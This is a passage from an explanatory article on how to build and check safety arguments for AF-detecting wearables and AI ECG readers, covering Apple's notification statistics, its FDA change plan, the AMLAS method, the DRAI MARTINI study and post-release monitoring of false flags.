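In the full study, notifications that coincided with a patch recording had a PPV of 84%, broadly similar to the sub-study's. This only partly confirms the sub-study's result, because its participants were also in the full study.

The official list of risks also shows that the decision made little use of rhythm categories. FDA gives false positives a single row, with clinical testing, software checks, bench testing and labelling as the controls. The row does not distinguish a wearer with sinus arrhythmia from one with AT or a loose strap.

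### Should other arrhythmias count as a benefit?

The watch arguably deserves some credit when a false AF alert leads to the discovery of another arrhythmia. A person whose notification came from a run of ventricular tachycardia may need treatment, and the watch prompted the visit that could uncover it. In the full Apple Heart Study, about 10% of the people with no AF on the patch had a short run of ventricular tachycardia. A PPV for AF alone counts such a person the same way as a healthy wearer whose watch slipped, which understates the value of the notification. The notification also describes the rhythm only as suggestive of AF, so finding a different arrhythmia does not make it unreasonable.

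The case against is stronger, at least for the 98.2% figure. Apple does not name the arrhythmias in the 11 people who make up the difference, and FDA blacked out the protocol's definition of "other irregular rhythm". If most of the 11 had frequent premature atrial contractions (PACs), the finding might justify some follow-up, but there is little evidence that alerting people to PACs improves their health. There was also no comparison group, and many people of the same age would show some arrhythmia on a week-long patch even if they had never received an alert.

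Counting every arrhythmia as a success would also reward a poor detector. Compare Apple's result with an invented detector that confuses PACs with AF far more often:

| | AF | Another arrhythmia | Neither | PPV for AF | PPV for any arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's sub-study | 45 | 11 | 1 | 78.9% | 98.2% |
| Invented detector | 20 | 36 | 1 | 35.1% | 98.2% |

The combined PPV does not distinguish between these two, although the second would send nearly twice as many people to a doctor with a false suspicion of AF as with a true one.

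Finding a rhythm other than AF matters if it changes the patient's care. Finding flutter or sustained ventricular tachycardia usually would, whereas finding occasional PACs would not. A manufacturer that wants credit for finding a rhythm should include it in the claim and show how often the device finds and misses it. Otherwise, the safety case should count only AF as the benefit and list the other rhythms separately so that readers can judge their importance.

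Apple has continued to use the combined figure. In 2021 it applied to release version 2.0 of the notification, and its summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IRNF App*, includes the 98.2% in a table of the older version's performance. The newer version uses a neural network trained on over three million pulse recordings that included sinus arrhythmia, PACs and premature ventricular beats. In the validation study, it notified 124 of the 140 people with AF and two of the 292 without it.

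That is a specificity of 99.3%, but two errors are too few to show much about causes or to predict the PPV in ordinary use, and the summary does not name the rhythms involved. If 1% of wearers had AF, the study's results would imply a PPV of about 57%, but given the uncertainty in specificity alone, the true value could be from about 27% to 92%.

### The 2023 change plan

A safety case for one version may not hold for the next. Normally a manufacturer has to ask the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to ask again for changes the FDA has agreed to in advance, if each new version passes the agreed tests.

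Apple obtained such a plan for its notification in July 2023, under the reference K231173. The public summary, also on Innolitics, allows four changes:

| Part of the software | Permitted changes | Test against version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tachogram classifier | Move the threshold, or retrain the same network on added data | Equivalent sensitivity and specificity |
| Confirmation rule | Change the number of irregular tachograms required, or the time allowed | Equivalent PPV |

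The plan has sensible limits. Apple cannot change the type of input, the type of output or the intended use, and it has to lock each new version before release, so the software never learns from users while running on their watches. A change to one part must not alter the other, which makes any effect easier to trace. Comparing every update with version 2.0, rather than only with the previous one, also prevents a series of small losses from adding up unnoticed.

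The published test for the confirmation rule has a gap, because a stricter rule can raise PPV while missing more AF. If a stricter rule had produced 100 true notifications and one false one in the validation study, instead of 124 and two, PPV would have risen from 98.4% to 99.0%, but sensitivity would have fallen from 89% to 71%. The full plan may contain a safeguard against this, but the summary lists only PPV.

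The test for the classifier covers both kinds of error, but overall specificity can stay nearly the same when performance on one rhythm changes. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 recordings without AF, 50 have frequent PACs. The old version wrongly flags five of those 50 and five of the other 950, for a specificity of 99.0%. If retraining doubles the errors on the PAC recordings, specificity falls only to 98.5%, which could be within the permitted margin.

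According to Innolitics, Apple's test sets must meet minimum requirements for age, sex, race and skin tone. These are important for an optical sensor, but the summary gives no minimum for any rhythm. If Apple also set minimums for PACs, premature ventricular beats, sinus arrhythmia and AT, with a limit on the errors in each, it could detect this kind of loss before release. Apple would need adjudicated recordings of each rhythm, including ones the watch had not flagged.

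### Regulatory duties and the AMLAS method

In its guidance on change plans, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, provide a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Apple's plan predates the guidance but has much the same structure. The FDA leaves the choice of subgroups largely to the manufacturer, so a plan may or may not break results down by rhythm.

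England's health service has the most explicit requirement for a safety case. Its DCB0129 standard requires manufacturers of health IT systems to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report, with a qualified clinician responsible for the work. A companion standard, DCB0160, places similar duties on the organisations that deploy the system. This division suits AF detectors because the manufacturer knows how often AT triggers a flag, but only the clinic knows who will read the trace and how quickly.

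The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout a device's life, collect data after release and report significant increases in certain incidents. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight for many medical devices that use AI. It also allows for changes the provider has specified in advance. EU institutions have since debated delaying and simplifying these duties for medical devices.

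None of these rules explains in detail how to argue that a neural network is safe. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The developer first identifies the hazards of the whole system, including the people who use it, and derives requirements for the network from them. The developer then has to justify the training data, the training process, the tests of the finished network and its performance once installed.

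For an AF detector, the hazard might be "a patient with AT starts anticoagulants needlessly". The developer could turn this into a requirement that the network flag no more than 5% of AT recordings as AF. The training data would need enough AT from enough different patients, and the test data would need AT that reviewers had labelled without seeing the detector's output. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the developer would need about 60 AT recordings, each from a different patient, if the detector misclassified none of them, and more if it misclassified any.

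### Testing a safety conclusion: DRAI MARTINI

The DRAI MARTINI study, in which expert panels judged reports from an AI model and from technicians, shows the risk of basing a safety argument on averages. Johnson and colleagues support sending the AI's reports directly to physicians partly by comparing the AI with troponin, a blood test that emergency departments use to rule out heart attacks. Their benchmarks, taken from troponin testing, are a PPV of 70% and a negative predictive value of 99% (99% of negative results are correct).

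The comparison has some merit because both tests look for dangerous conditions that doctors do not want to miss, and in both cases a physician decides what to do about a positive result. For AF, the AI also meets the first benchmark, while the existing practice of using technicians would not. The study's rates per 1,000 patients imply a negative predictive value of 99.9% for the AI and 98.6% for technicians.

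However, a high negative predictive value is easy to achieve when a condition is rare. If five patients in 1,000 have a dangerous rhythm, a detector that never reports it will still be right about 99.5% of its negative results. The benchmark is therefore almost meaningless for the rarest arrhythmias. The AI's overall sensitivity of 98.6% is much better evidence that it seldom misses a critical arrhythmia.

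The PPV benchmark has a different weakness, because an average can meet the target even when the PPV for one arrhythmia is low. The AI's average across the critical arrhythmias was 71.3%, just above the target, but this combines 82.3% for AF with 65.7% for asystole and 27.2% for ventricular tachycardia. Nearly three in four reports of ventricular tachycardia were false, and a patient with one of those reports might face an urgent admission or an unnecessary drug.

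A PPV of 27% could still be acceptable, because missing ventricular tachycardia can be fatal, technicians missed much more of it than the AI did, and a physician may be able to reject a false report in a minute by looking at the strip. However, the study used old recordings, so it did not test whether physicians who received the AI's reports would catch the errors, or how they would act on the ones they missed. The study supports the claim that the AI misses far fewer critical arrhythmias than technicians do. Showing that clinics can safely do without technicians also requires a limit on false reports for each rhythm, based on the harm they cause, and a test of the physicians who would take over the checking.

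### Monitoring after release

A safety case depends on assumptions about patients and devices that can stop being true. Reviewed flags offer an early warning, because the mix of causes can change before anyone comes to harm. These invented counts are from a clinic that reviews every flag:

| Cause of false flag | Usual quarter | After younger patients join | After a faulty sensor update |
|---|---|---|---|
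| PACs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sinus arrhythmia | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Noise and miscounted beats | 50 | 50 | 110 |
| Other | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 214 | 260 |

In the third column, the total rises by only 7%, but flags caused by sinus arrhythmia more than double. The detector may be working as before, but on a population that the original tests hardly covered. In the last column, the extra flags come from poor signals, so the clinic should check whether they all come from one device model, software version or batch of electrodes.

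The clinic should track the number of flags per patient monitored as well as each cause's share. The share due to PACs falls from 50% to 38% in the last column even though the number of PAC flags has not changed. A new review form or a new reader can also alter the mix of causes, so it helps to have several readers label the same small set of old strips each quarter. If their labels for those strips change, a shift in the mix may be due to how they read the strips rather than to a change in the patients.

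If false flags and confirmed AF both fall over the same period, the detector may have become less sensitive, so the clinic should also check some unflagged recordings where it can.

This kind of monitoring is easiest for implants and patches, whose manufacturers often run the systems that clinics use for review. A watch manufacturer may never learn what the wearer's doctor decided, and an optical notification comes without an ECG. US reporting rules provide little of this missing information because they focus on deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. A manufacturer could instead pay clinicians to read watch ECGs that a sample of notified users are asked to record immediately after the notification. The US study of 6,765 watch users did something similar, and most of the notified people its researchers assessed sent at least one ECG.

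The safety case should also state in advance what change will trigger an investigation. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between the 10 and 24 sinus arrhythmia flags in the table only about 2% of the time, if the number of people monitored was steady and each flag came from a different patient. If one athlete produced 15 of the 24, the clinic may only need to reprogram that athlete's monitor.
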